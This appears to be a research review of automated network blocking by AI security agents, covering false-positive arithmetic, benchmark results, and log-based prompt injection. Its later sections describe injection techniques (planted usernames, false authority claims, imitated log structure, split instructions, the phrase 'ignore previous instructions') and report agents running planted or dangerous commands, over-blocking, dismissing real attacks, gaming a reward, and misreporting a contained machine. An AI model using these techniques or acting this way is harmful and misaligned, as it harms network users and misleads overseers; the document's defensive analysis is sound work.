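If a system automatically blocks the sources of UDP traffic, an attacker can forge those sources and so choose who gets blocked. The fail2ban settings include a rule for DNS servers that is switched off, with a warning that it might provide "an easy way for implementing a DoS against a chosen victim". (DoS, or denial of service, means making a service unavailable.) On a mailing list for DNS operators, someone asked about using fail2ban against a flood of unwanted queries, and John Kristoff replied that people had "gotten badly burned" by blocking forged sources, though not often. In *Millions of './ANY/IN' queries denied*, Reindl (2021) described how an attacker could send queries that appear to come from Google and large internet providers, whose servers look up names for millions of people. If the victim's DNS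 server blocks those servers, those people can no longer find the victim's website.

Networks can prevent forgery by discarding outgoing packets whose source address isn't theirs, but many don't. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*, a draft for the internet's main standards body, report that only 1.6 percent of the internet's networks take part in an initiative that recommends such filtering, and not all of those do it. The extent of filtering is hard to know because tests from inside a network rely on volunteers. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Sep 2025* (2025) lists a North American network, ACS-INTERNET, that was first found letting forged packets out in 2016 and was still doing so that month. CAIDA's *Spoofer Report for NANOG for Mar 2026* (2026) lists it as fixed, more than nine years after the first detection.

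### Outages, and the worst addresses to lose

The best-documented outages from over-broad blocking come from court orders against piracy. Under these orders, internet providers block traffic to an IP address, as an agent does when it cuts a network off from an attacker's control server. In August 2022, an Austrian court had providers block 11 of Cloudflare's addresses to stop 14 websites. According to Cloudflare, thousands of other sites became unreachable in Austria over two days. Cloudflare gives most customers' sites an address from a shared pool, so blocking one address can cut off many unrelated sites.

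Cloudflare has a commercial interest in opposing such orders, but Austria's telecoms regulator reached a similar view. According to TorrentFreak (2023), the regulator prohibited blocking by IP address and allowed only blocks on domain names, because many websites can share one address. In Spain, a Barcelona court ruling of December 2024 let providers block addresses that carried illegal football streams. Skudonet, a software vendor, says these blocks also made thousands of unrelated sites unreachable. An agent cutting off a malicious site can likewise block either its address or its domain name, and blocking the name is usually narrower.

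Harm from automatic security blocks is harder to document because the person who set up the block often never hears about it. A blocked customer gets no reply and may assume the site is down. Ramanathan and colleagues point out that operators cannot measure how many legitimate users a blocking mechanism turns away.

Blocking some addresses does much more harm than blocking others. If an agent blocks the address that administrators connect from, they can't log in to remove the block. If it blocks the server that collects monitoring data, alerts stop arriving and the network appears normal. Blocking an update server has no immediate symptoms, but machines stop receiving security fixes. Blocking a payment provider stops sales within seconds. Blocking an identity service, which checks logins for a company's other systems, can lock out everybody at once, including the people who would repair the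 damage.

Several of these also look hostile in a log. A monitoring server connects to one machine after another, much as a port scan does, and an identity service may pass on thousands of other people's failed logins. The fail2ban settings include an optional rule for Nagios, a monitoring program, that bans an address after one unauthorised probe, because only the owner's Nagios server should ever make one. If that server moves to a new address and nobody updates the list of permitted addresses, its first probe could get it banned. By default, the settings file exempts only the addresses a machine uses to refer to itself.

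### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even if every address belonged to one person, an accurate detector could still block mostly harmless people, because attackers are rare. Suppose 100,000 addresses contact a network in a day and 100 of them are hostile. A detector catches 99 percent of the hostile addresses and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. It flags 99 attackers and 999 harmless addresses, 1,098 in all. The probability that a flagged address is hostile is

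```
          0.001 × 0.99                   99
-------------------------------  =  ----------  ≈  9%
0.001 × 0.99  +  0.999 × 0.01        99 + 999
```

If the agent blocks everything the detector flags, about ten of every eleven blocks are wrong. Catching all 100 attackers would raise the share of correct blocks only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent, but cutting the false-positive rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to about 50 percent.

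Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small office network that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2 percent would be. Axelsson worried that staff would start ignoring the alarms. An agent with a blocking tool may instead act on all of them, including the false ones.

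The same effect can make a test result misleading. In Fu and Williams's test of VibeWAF, half of all requests were attacks, and 74 percent of the blocked requests were attacks. If only one request in 1,000 were an attack, and the error rates stayed the same, about 3 in 1,000 blocks would be correct.

A detector's settings can make wrong blocks more likely. NIST's 2007 *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)* explains that reducing missed attacks usually increases false positives, and that many organisations accept this trade-off. Settings chosen for alerts that people read can therefore be poorly suited to automatic blocking.

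### When a block is worth its cost

A 9 percent chance of being right doesn't settle whether to block. That also depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that an address is hostile, A the cost of missing an attack and B the cost of a wrong block. Leaving the address alone has an expected cost of pA, since it does harm only if the address is hostile. Blocking has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, since it does harm only if the address is innocent. Blocking is cheaper when

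```
(1 − p)B  <  pA        which means        p  >  B / (A + B)
```

If a missed attack costs $8,000 and a wrong block costs $2,000, the threshold is 2,000/10,000, or 20 percent. The 9 percent alert is below that, so the agent should look for more evidence before it blocks. If many people share the address and a wrong block costs $40,000, the threshold rises to 83 percent.

Even 83 percent is too low if innocent people share the attacker's address, because the formula assumes that a correct block costs nothing. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general version that allows correct decisions to have costs. If a correct block costs S, the threshold becomes B/(A + B − S). On a heavily shared address, the other users lose access whether or not an attacker is among them, so S is about as large as B and the threshold is roughly B/A. With the figures above,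 that is 40,000/8,000, or 5. No probability can be that high, so the agent shouldn't block the address even if it is certain that an attacker is using it. It needs a narrower action, such as closing only the SSH port to that address or locking the account under attack.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different starting points. A security team might record a stopped attack as a gain of $8,000 and a missed one as a loss of $8,000. This counts the same $8,000 twice, which raises A to $16,000 and lowers the threshold from 20 to 11 percent. The agent then blocks more people than it should.

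A short timeout lowers B. If a wrong block costs $2,000 when it lasts an hour, and the cost is proportional to its length, a ten-minute block costs about $333. That lowers the threshold to 4 percent, so the 9 percent alert justifies a block. But a shorter block may prevent less harm. If the attacker comes back after ten minutes and the block prevents only a quarter of the damage, it saves $2,000 instead of $8,000, and the threshold is 14 percent. Shortening the block also doesn't reduce every cost, because a customer whose payment fails may buy elsewhere however soon the block ends.

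### What the rule leaves out

The rule compares blocking now with never blocking, but an agent can often wait and check. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* observes that acting on every signal is costly while ignoring signals makes detection useless, and proposes policies based on waiting. Suppose the agent runs another check on the 1,098 flagged addresses, as accurate as the original detector, and blocks only those that fail it. With A at $8,000 and B at $2,000, the costs are roughly as follows:

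| Policy | Wrong blocks | Detected attacks left alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block every flagged address | 999 | 0 | $1,998,000 |
| Block none | 0 | 99 | $792,000 |
| Check again, with independent errors | 10 | 1 | $28,000 |
| Check again, but clear only half the harmless addresses | 500 | 1 | $1,008,000 |

The extra check helps a lot if its errors are independent of the detector's, although the table leaves out any harm the attackers do in the meantime. If the check tends to make the same mistakes as the detector, the agent does worse than if it had blocked nobody. A language model that reads only the alert and the log line behind it may well repeat the detector's mistake, because both rely on the same evidence. An inventory showing that the address belongs to the company's own monitoring server would be more useful than a second reading of the log.

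The rule is applied to one address at a time and the harms are added up, but several wrong blocks together can do far more harm than that sum. If a payment provider sends its traffic from four addresses, blocking one might slow some payments, while blocking all four stops every sale. An agent that misreads one of these addresses is likely to misread the others in the same way, so it may block all four.

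Attackers also respond to the defence, which can change p, but the rule treats p as fixed. Someone who knows that fail2ban bans an address at the tenth failure can make nine guesses every ten minutes, or almost 1,300 a day from one address. Attackers can rent new addresses after a block or use shared ones that a defender is reluctant to block. They may also be able to plant false evidence against a harmless address in the logs.

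### Failing to block

Failing to block can also do harm, and the agent should block on weak evidence if the possible attack is serious enough. If a missed attack would cost $1 million and a wrong block $2,000, the agent should block whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.2 percent. It should therefore block on the 9 percent alert, even though it will usually be wrong. Elkan gives the example of a bank that refuses a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate.

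Delay can make a block useless. Once the attacker in the password case has guessed a password, they can log in from another address even if 203.0.113.45 is blocked. Someone then has to reset the account and find out what the attacker did with it. An average value for A can hide this risk, because most password guessing fails and causes little damage, while one successful guess may expose a whole company.

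Removing a block can be as harmful as never adding it. If a customer complains and the agent unblocks a shared address, the attacker behind it gets back in along with the customer. A block that times out during an attack can also let the attacker back in. To deal with repeat offenders, fail2ban has an optional rule that reads its own log and bans them for a week on every port. But the rule counts earlier bans without checking whether they were justified. If mistyped passwords keep triggering ten-minute bans on a company's gateway, the rule can ban everyone who works there for a week.

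## Do the models know when to block and when to hold back?

To weigh the harm of a wrong block against that of a missed attack, an agent must estimate reasonably well how likely its target is to be hostile, and hold back when that likelihood is too low. Many tests of language models in security check only whether a model can name the attack. A few experiments also give the model containment tools and record what it does with them.

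### Fifteen steps to stop an attack

*OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulator built for this purpose. Each episode is one incident in which an attacker sends a phishing email, uses a stolen password, moves to another machine, reaches data and tries to send it out. A second language model plays the attacker, but fixed rules limit it to these stages.

The defending model has 15 steps. It can search logs, open an email or alert, isolate a machine, block a web domain or reset a user's account, and it finishes by submitting a report. It has no tool for blocking an IP address, and the closest action is blocking a domain. The actions affect only the simulation. A model gets no credit for containment if it writes that it should isolate a machine but never calls the tool.

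Barnes uses four main measures:

- **Containment rate:** the share of episodes in which the model takes at least one containment action.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of episodes in which it takes at least one wrong containment action.
- **Evidence-gated action rate:** the share of containment actions that the model takes after fetching trusted evidence about the target.
- **Time to first containment:** the step at which it first acts.

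The false-positive rate is the share of episodes in which a model makes at least one mistake, no matter how many it makes. An attack is under way in every episode, so OpenSec doesn't test whether a model can leave a harmless alert alone, although Barnes's post on the results, *frontier security agents lack restraint* (2026), describes the rate as the share of episodes that the models should have left alone.

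The post gives results for eight models, each tested on 40 episodes. The "Erred when it acted" column below is the false-positive rate divided by the containment rate.

| Model | Acted | Erred | Erred when it acted | Wrong actions per correct one | Evidence first | First action (step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 92.5% | 93% | 0.39 | 72.2% | 9.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 98% | 0.79 | 62.6% | 7.8 |
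| DeepSeek v3.2 | 92.5% | 65.0% | 70% | 0.42 | 54.2% | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 57.5% | 77% | 0.44 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45.0% | 72% | 0.44 | 39.2% | 10.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% | 0.45 | 37.5% | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 97.5% | 60.0% | 62% | 0.21 | 35.2% | 4.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.5% | 45.0% | 86% | 0.69 | 26.7% | 10.6 |

GPT-5.2 acted in every episode and made at least one mistake in 82.5 percent of them. Sonnet 4.5 acted in 62.5 percent of episodes and made at least one mistake in 45 percent, and the post singles it out for restraint. But when Sonnet 4.5 acted, it took almost as many wrong actions per correct one as GPT-5.2. Much of its advantage came from the 15 episodes in which it did nothing, and in all 15 the attacker reached the last stage.

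Compared with GPT-5.2, Sonnet 4.5 had 15 fewer episodes with a wrong action and 15 more with no action. If a missed attack cost $8,000 and an episode with a wrong action cost $2,000, GPT-5.2's errors would cost $66,000 and Sonnet 4.5's would cost $156,000. Sonnet 4.5's errors would cost less than GPT-5.2's only if a wrong action cost more than a missed attack.

### Is the fault restraint or detection?

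The post concludes that the models can detect threats but lack restraint. Its main evidence is that every model found the real threat whenever it acted. It also reports that all eight models began with nearly the same searches in the same order, whatever the scenario, and that many containment actions came before the model had looked up the target.

A model can catch the real threat without being able to tell it from anything else, though, because a model that isolates every machine will always isolate the compromised one. According to Barnes's paper, three of the four models tested did roughly this. A model that isolates a harmless machine may also have wrongly judged it to be hostile, which is a failure of detection. According to the post, GPT-5.2 repeatedly blocked harmless domains such as billing.example.com, apparently because attackers often target finance systems. That looks like a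 mistaken belief about the domain, which more patience alone would not correct.

An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking the model how likely each machine is to be hostile and comparing its answers with its actions. A model that isolates a machine it considers 10 percent likely to be hostile lacks restraint, at least if a wrong isolation is seriously disruptive. If it considers a harmless machine 95 percent likely to be hostile, the problem is detection. OpenSec records the actions but not these probabilities.

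The table gives little support to the post's explanation that models err because they investigate too briefly. GPT-5.2 Codex first acted at about step 4, as early as GPT-5.2, yet it made the fewest wrong actions per correct one. Sonnet 4.6 waited until about step 10 and fetched trusted evidence more often than any other model, but still erred in 92.5 percent of episodes. The evidence-gated rate measures only whether the model looked at evidence about a machine, not whether that evidence justified isolating it.

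Some of the errors are also debatable. GPT-5.2 often isolated the machine that the attacker was moving to, which OpenSec counts as wrong. A human responder might well do the same to stop the attack from spreading. Unlike Nyberg and colleagues, Barnes tested no people and set the thresholds for good calibration by comparing models with one another.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes a clearer case of good detection followed by bad action. In a simulated incident, one agent worked out from its own records that an attack was running on the machine vpn-gw-2, but the lead agent had already contained vpn-gw-1. The first agent objected and gave its evidence, but the lead refused to change the target. In the text of its final record, the first agent named vpn-gw-2 as the compromised machine, but it entered vpn-gw-1 in the field for the contained machine.

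### How firm are the OpenSec figures?

Barnes has published two different sets of results. The preprint of 3 February 2026 reports that GPT-5.2 erred in 97 percent of episodes and Sonnet 4.5 in 72 percent, while the post gives 82.5 and 45 percent. Both describe 40 episodes per model. The number of scenarios is also unclear. The post mentions 60 test scenarios, 20 at each of three difficulty levels, but reports 40 standard-level episodes. If there were only 20 standard scenarios, some must have run more than once. Even if all 40 episodes were independent, the margin of error on Sonnet 4.5's 45 percent would be about 15 percentage points either way.

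The test settings may also have made some models perform worse. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), the project's leaderboard, limits output to 600 tokens, or a few hundred words. Kimi K2.5 reasoned before answering because that is its default, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 did not. Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 erred about twice as often as the older Sonnet 4.5. The results stop in February 2026, and much stronger models have come out since.

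Every scenario also contains an indirect prompt injection, which is text that an attacker plants in data the model will read. Crude commands such as "ignore previous instructions" worked in at most 7.5 percent of episodes. Fake security advisories and forged log entries worked far more often, with success rates ranging from 15 percent for three of the models to 45 percent for Opus 4.6. Multi-step or multilingual attacks succeeded at most 15 percent of the time. A model's restraint did not predict how well it resisted injections. In the preprint, DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 contained threats in much the same way, but injections succeeded twice as often against DeepSeek.

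These rates may be too high. OpenSec counts an attack as successful when any tool call contains something, such as a domain name, that appeared only in planted text. By that definition, a model that searched the logs for a planted domain to check whether it was real would also count as compromised.

### Training a model on the score

OpenSec gives each episode a score that Barnes also used for training. A correct containment action earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 0.5, and each step costs 0.1. Wrong actions of one type can cost at most 1 point in total, and a missed attack carries no penalty. If a model thinks a machine is hostile with probability p, isolating it raises the expected score when

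```
p × 1  −  (1 − p) × 0.5  >  0.1        which means        p  >  0.4
```

After two wrong isolations the model has reached the cap, so another mistake lowers the score only by the 0.1 deducted for the step. Isolating a third machine then raises the expected score whenever p is above 0.1, so a model maximizing this score should become less careful after two mistakes.

This score may explain the behaviour of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, after Barnes trained it by reinforcement learning. The trained model acted in 75 percent of episodes and made errors in 70 percent, but correctly contained only 47.5 percent of the real targets. The score doesn't explain the behaviour of the eight models in the table, because they weren't trained on it.

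The preprint concludes that training taught the model to act less often but no more accurately, while the post concludes that it taught the model to act more often. The trained model's figures are the same in both, but each compares them with Sonnet 4.5, whose containment rate fell from 85 to 62.5 percent between the two sets of results. To show what training changed, Barnes would have to compare the trained Qwen model with the same model before training.

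### Dismissing real attacks

Language models appear too quick to act in OpenSec, but models that can dismiss alerts often make the opposite mistake and dismiss real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a company of 200 people with systems modelled on Google's published designs. Conventional software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then read each alert with up to 25 of the events behind it. If the model answered "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, the system closed the alert.

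Gemini 4 cut false alarms from 32.7 to 3.3 a day. But it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the conventional software had found. A smaller Gemini model did so for 17. No answer cited an event that was missing from the alert, so the models misjudged real evidence rather than inventing it.

Confidence scores could help if they were accurate. Canale measured them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the actual outcome. A perfect score is 0, and answering 50 percent every time would score 0.25. The two Gemini models scored 0.25 and 0.18. A small model that Canale trained stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, because all its training examples used that number.

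Canale also trained this small model by reinforcement learning and got results similar to Barnes's. The model earned 1 point for closing a false alarm, lost 1 for closing an attack, earned 0.5 for sending an attack to a person, and earned nothing for sending a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, the expected score is 1 − 2p for closing it and 0.5p for sending it to a person. Closing is therefore better whenever p is below 0.4, a threshold far too high for most real attacks.

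Before reinforcement learning, the model wrongly closed 36 percent of alerts from types of attack it had never seen. Afterwards it closed between 43 and 86 percent in all six runs. Canale suggests that the model learned the incentive in the reward, but could not test this directly. A heavier penalty for closing attacks gave mixed results. More training on labelled examples, without reinforcement learning, lowered the figure to 13 percent.

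In a further test, the simulated system acted on the model's verdicts without waiting for a person. It contained 17 attacks in a median of 8.9 minutes and needed 6 human reviews a day. When every alert went to a person instead, the system contained 32 attacks, but the median time rose to 28.7 minutes and the number of reviews to 76 a day.

Of the 16 automatic actions a day, 2 hit harmless activity that resembled an attack. This error rate is low partly because the simulation produced so many attacks, at least 35 a day for 200 people. If attacks were a hundred times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the system would still take 2 wrong actions a day but only about one correct action a week, even assuming the other 14 actions were all correct. About one action in 15 would then be right.

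Models also miss attacks that raise no alert. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models disk copies from ten compromised cloud machines, along with alerts and scan results. The models had to report what had happened and propose repairs, but the repairs were not carried out. They reliably found the problems that the alerts exposed but struggled to search the disks for intrusions that had raised no alert. No model found all the damage and proposed complete repairs for any of the ten machines. Restraint alone would not make such a model safe to rely on, because it would still fail to act on attacks it hadn't noticed.

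### Blocking traffic in CAGE 4

CAGE 4 is a competition in which software defends a simulated company network. Five defenders each watch part of the network while an attacker tries to spread and simulated employees try to work. The defenders can inspect machines, set up decoys, remove malicious processes, restore a machine from a clean copy, and block traffic between network zones. They lose points when employees can't use a service, whether the attacker or a defender caused the outage.

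In *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a simulated network to compare language models with defenders trained by reinforcement learning. A team of five defenders using GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, averaged −2,547 points, while a team based on KEEP, a leading competition entry, averaged −493. Each setting ran for only two episodes of 500 steps, but the gap is far larger than the variation between attackers. Against an attacker that concentrated on disrupting services, the language models did worse than defenders that did nothing.

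The researchers compared how KEEP and o3-mini, the language model that had scored best alongside four KEEP defenders, chose their actions in one episode each. KEEP mostly monitored, waited or removed malicious processes, and seemed to block traffic only as a last resort. o3-mini mostly set up decoys and inspected machines. It blocked traffic when another defender reported a possible compromise, but usually chose a decoy or further inspection if an attacker had only an ordinary user's access elsewhere in the network.

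This apparent good judgement may be due to the prompt, since Castro and colleagues point out that it warned the model that blocking could disrupt users. They also gave the model no option to wait, so that it would stay active, whereas KEEP could wait and often did. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether the language model would have held back if it could, and a different description of the blocking tool might have changed how often it blocked.

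The model's written reasons contained mistakes that its actions alone would not have revealed. The defenders send each other eight-bit messages. Five bits show where hostile activity came from, two show its severity and one shows whether the sender is busy. The model sometimes attributed a message from defender 3 to defender 4, or changed the meaning of an action. Because it used these messages to decide when to block, such a mistake could lead it to cut off the wrong part of the network. When an earlier version of the prompt didn't define "Remove", a model misinterpreted the command as disconnecting a machine, when it deletes malicious processes.

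Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, found that the simulator silently discards any command sent to a defender that is still busy with its last one. The language model had no way to wait, so it had to choose an action even when it was busy. A count of the actions it chose may therefore include blocks that the simulator never carried out.

An agent can also judge well and still score poorly on CAGE 4. The simulator deducts a point for every command to restore a machine, even if it discards the command. Rice and colleagues wrote a simple rule that restored the right machine 65 percent of the time by KEEP's criterion, compared with 46 percent for KEEP. When the rule sent commands without checking whether the defender was busy, it scored 333 points below KEEP, almost entirely because of these deductions. When it waited for the defender to be free, its score was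 too close to KEEP's to tell which did better.

### Planners that propose a response

Several research systems write a response plan and leave someone else to carry it out. In *From Threat Intelligence to Firewall Rules* (Bonfanti, Colaiacomo and colleagues, 2026), a language model picks out specific terms from written reports about attacks and groups them under broader ones. It then writes code for an expert system, a program that reasons from fixed rules, and the expert system produces iptables rules. Nobody installed the iptables rules on a working firewall.

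Security experts rated the output for technical correctness, faithfulness to the report and scope. The experts agreed moderately with one another (0.50 to 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but Bonfanti and colleagues don't report the ratings themselves. Agreement doesn't show that the rules were good, because experts can agree that a rule is too broad. In a separate test of how well the model recognised attack techniques in reports, the method scored 0.33 out of 1, slightly above the 0.31 for an ordinary step-by-step prompt.

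*Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, which Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, describes a planner built on a 14-billion-parameter model. They trained the model on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses, most of them written by larger models. At each step, the planner proposes three actions, simulates three possible recoveries after each, and picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery. It only advises people, and its developers say that critical decisions still need human oversight.

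In tests on logs from 25 published incidents, the planner took an average of 13.5 steps per incident to recover the system, counting an extra step for actions that included superfluous work. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three much larger models, averaged 16.2. Each of the four failed to recover the system in 3 to 4.5 percent of cases. Looking ahead through simulated recoveries clearly helped the planner, since its average rose to 20.9 steps without them.

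The paper also reports that 8.4 percent of the planner's actions were ineffective, but 8.4 may be the number of ineffective actions, not a percentage. For every model and dataset, subtracting the reported percentage from the recovery time leaves about 5, roughly the number of steps a typical incident needs. If these figures are counts, the planner spent well over half of its recovery time on steps that achieved nothing.

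Hammar and colleagues define a hallucinated action as one that doesn't shorten the expected recovery. They prove that the planner will reject such actions if it has at least one useful candidate and

```
δ  >  2η × J × (J′ + 1)
```

Here δ is the smallest amount of time that a useful action saves, η is the total error in the model's predicted probabilities, and J and J′ are the longest true and predicted recovery times. If J and J′ are both 13 steps and δ is one step, η must be below about 0.003. Few models could predict the effects of a security action that accurately. The planner can still work when the condition is not met, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

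The planner also needs at least one useful proposal to choose from. If each of three proposals has a 40 percent chance of being useless, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are useless is 0.4³, or 6.4 percent. But the errors may not be independent, because a model that misreads a log entry may repeat the mistake in all three proposals and in the simulations.

A harmful block may not count as a hallucination. If blocking a shared address stops the attacker but also locks out a thousand customers, it still shortens the recovery, so the planner ranks it higher. Hammar and colleagues leave measures other than recovery time to future work. Their tests included five false alarms, which could have shown whether the models hold back when there is no attack. But they report their main results by dataset, so those results don't show what the models did in those five cases.

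*In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* extends this planner by comparing the alerts it predicted with those that arrive. If they differ too much, GPT-5.2 revises the system's guess about the attacker's methods. The average recovery time fell to 10.3 steps, 23 percent below Hammar and colleagues' result. But GPT-5.2 also judged which actions were superfluous, whereas the earlier paper compared the plans with known correct responses. The figures for the four competing models are identical in both papers, so if the researchers reused them, the old and new systems were scored by different methods.

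Speed is another problem, because the system needs about 20 minutes to write a five-action plan. Ransomware can encrypt machines within a few minutes, so the first containment step might arrive too late. The system only proposed its actions in these tests.

The planner's predictions of coming alerts were also least reliable during normal activity, when they scored 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1. They scored between 0.74 and 0.88 for the most common kinds of attack. The researchers attribute this to false alarms, which follow no pattern that the model could learn.

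## Can attackers steer the agent through the logs it reads?

Language models misjudge alerts even when nobody is trying to fool them, and an attacker can make this worse by writing some of the evidence. In the password-guessing case, the attacker also chooses the usernames, and the SSH server copies each one into its log. If the attacker enters a sentence instead of a username, an agent investigating the failed logins will read that sentence while deciding what to block. This is a form of indirect prompt injection, which OpenSec builds into each of its scenarios.

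### Which parts of a log an attacker can write

Indirect prompt injection usually requires an attacker to plant text in a web page or document that the model will later open. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) explain in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that logs make this easier, because defenders record hostile traffic on purpose, so an attacker can add text to a log just by sending a request. The same request can contain both an attempted break-in and text meant to hide it. An agent can't safely skip such an entry, because it is also the evidence of the attack.

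Failed requests are especially useful to an attacker. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) points out that well-designed applications log the input that caused an error, because engineers need it to find the fault.

The attacker controls only part of the log entry. When an SSH login fails, the server records the time and source address, and the attacker supplies only the username. Fail2ban extracts the address with a fixed pattern, but a language model reads the whole line as text and has no reliable way to tell which parts came from the attacker.

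In LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs*, a consultant at the security company planted text in web requests and attempted usernames, then asked three models to summarise the logs. Each model reported a false source address from the planted text, although the true address was in the same entry. One also named the wrong workstation and recommended checking the false address for malicious activity. An agent with a blocking tool could make the same mistake and cut off whoever uses that address. Forging the source address has a similar result, but planting text also works with SSH.

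LevelBlue gives one successful response for each example, so its demonstrations don't measure how often the attack works. But they show that limits on field length may offer little protection, since Windows recorded a 120-character username although its documentation gave a limit of 20. Microsoft decided that this didn't need an immediate fix.

*Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) presents a design for agents that investigate intrusions into cloud systems. It assumes from the start that attackers write part of the telemetry, and recommends that similar systems be built on the same assumption.

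### Hiding an attack or inventing one

Seymour's conference abstract, *Poisoning the SOC*, lists four things that planted text can do: suppress a detection, start a pointless investigation, prevent any analysis, or direct the agent's tools. If the agent blocks addresses, an attacker who suppresses a detection stays connected, and a false detection may get someone uninvolved blocked.

Pandey and Bhujang tested which kinds of text planted in logs can steer a model. They gave GPT-4o-mini sets of 200 synthetic log entries, 120 of them malicious, and planted text in every malicious entry. The model had to label each entry, summarise it or recommend a response. The table shows the share of malicious entries for which the attack succeeded when the model had no defence.

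| Planted text | Labelled harmless | Misleading summary | Unsafe recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order to disregard instructions | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| A false claim of authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| An imitation of the log's own structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| An order disguised as encoded data | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An attacker might insert text into a log entry that appears to come from an administrator who has already cleared it. The attacker can also imitate the log's structure so that the entry seems to end early, with a finished verdict after it. Both techniques make the matter look settled, whereas a direct order to the model is easy to recognise as an attack.

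The experiment had no runs without planted text, but the runs with disguised orders provide much the same baseline. GPT-4o-mini labelled none of the malicious entries harmless in those runs, so it could evidently recognise the attacks. The false claims of authority therefore account for almost all of the 68 percent.

The misleading summaries usually omitted the attack, played it down or presented it as needing no action. They rarely described it as harmless outright, so software that checked only for an explicit "benign" verdict would have missed nearly all of them.

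*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher success rates in a larger test. Its benchmark, LogInject, has 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contain attacks. The attacks had four goals: hiding activity, creating false positives, extracting information and taking over the output. Against three production models, they succeeded 83.4 percent of the time on average, and up to 88.2 percent.

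Karanjai and colleagues also split planted text across several log entries so that no single entry contained the whole instruction. These attacks succeeded 76.4 percent of the time. A filter that checks entries one at a time can miss an instruction that the model can still piece together from several entries.

Blocking the sender doesn't remove planted text from stored logs, so an agent may still read it weeks after the traffic stopped, when someone asks the agent about those logs.

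Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* reports a much lower rate. It tested five open models that summarise incidents by giving them a poisoned security log, and 362 of 2,250 runs (16.1 percent) ended in a breach. That figure combines nine test conditions, so it doesn't measure how undefended models behave.

### From bad advice to executed commands

An agent may act on planted text before anyone sees it, whereas an analyst reading a summary may notice that it is wrong. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents that diagnose faults in cloud systems and can run commands to repair them. The benchmark has 32 attacks hidden in server logs, error reports and similar records, plus 10 harmless records for comparison. The study ran each of eight models on every record five times. The test software intercepted the commands, so none took effect.

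| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran any dangerous command | Ran the planted command when told not to make fixes | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 0% | 4% |
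| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 19.4% | 0% | 0% |

The disguised attacks were worded like ordinary repair notes. GPT-4o followed one obvious attack in none of five trials, but it followed another, which cited a made-up company procedure, in all five. Devstral's output justified a planted command on the grounds that the log documented the solution. Of the eight models, all but the two Claude models ran commands that would have let an attacker execute code on the company's systems.

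Models sometimes did something dangerous even after recognising an attack. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the attack in 115 of 160 trials and never ran the planted command, but in 31 trials it ran a different command that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro once removed a suspicious web address from a planted command and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

Even when the records contained no attack, Llama ran dangerous commands in 44 percent of trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 18 percent. Some of these harmless records described incidents that staff had already resolved, including the commands they had used. Opus's rate was no higher when the records contained attacks, so many of its dangerous commands may have had nothing to do with the attacker. The classification is rough because Shah's software matched commands against an unvalidated list of patterns, and some of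 the "dangerous" commands may have been reasonable repairs.

Telling the agents to investigate without making any fixes stopped most of the attacks, and no model ran a dangerous command on a harmless record under that instruction. But an agent that follows the instruction can't block anything either, so it can only advise. Nothing else prevents it from acting if the model fails to follow the instruction.

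*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate networks. The agents read tickets, alerts, firewall logs and chat messages, then chose one of six simulated tools, the most powerful of which changed a network's configuration. With no defence, three small open models chose an unsafe action in 82.5 percent of 240 attack trials.

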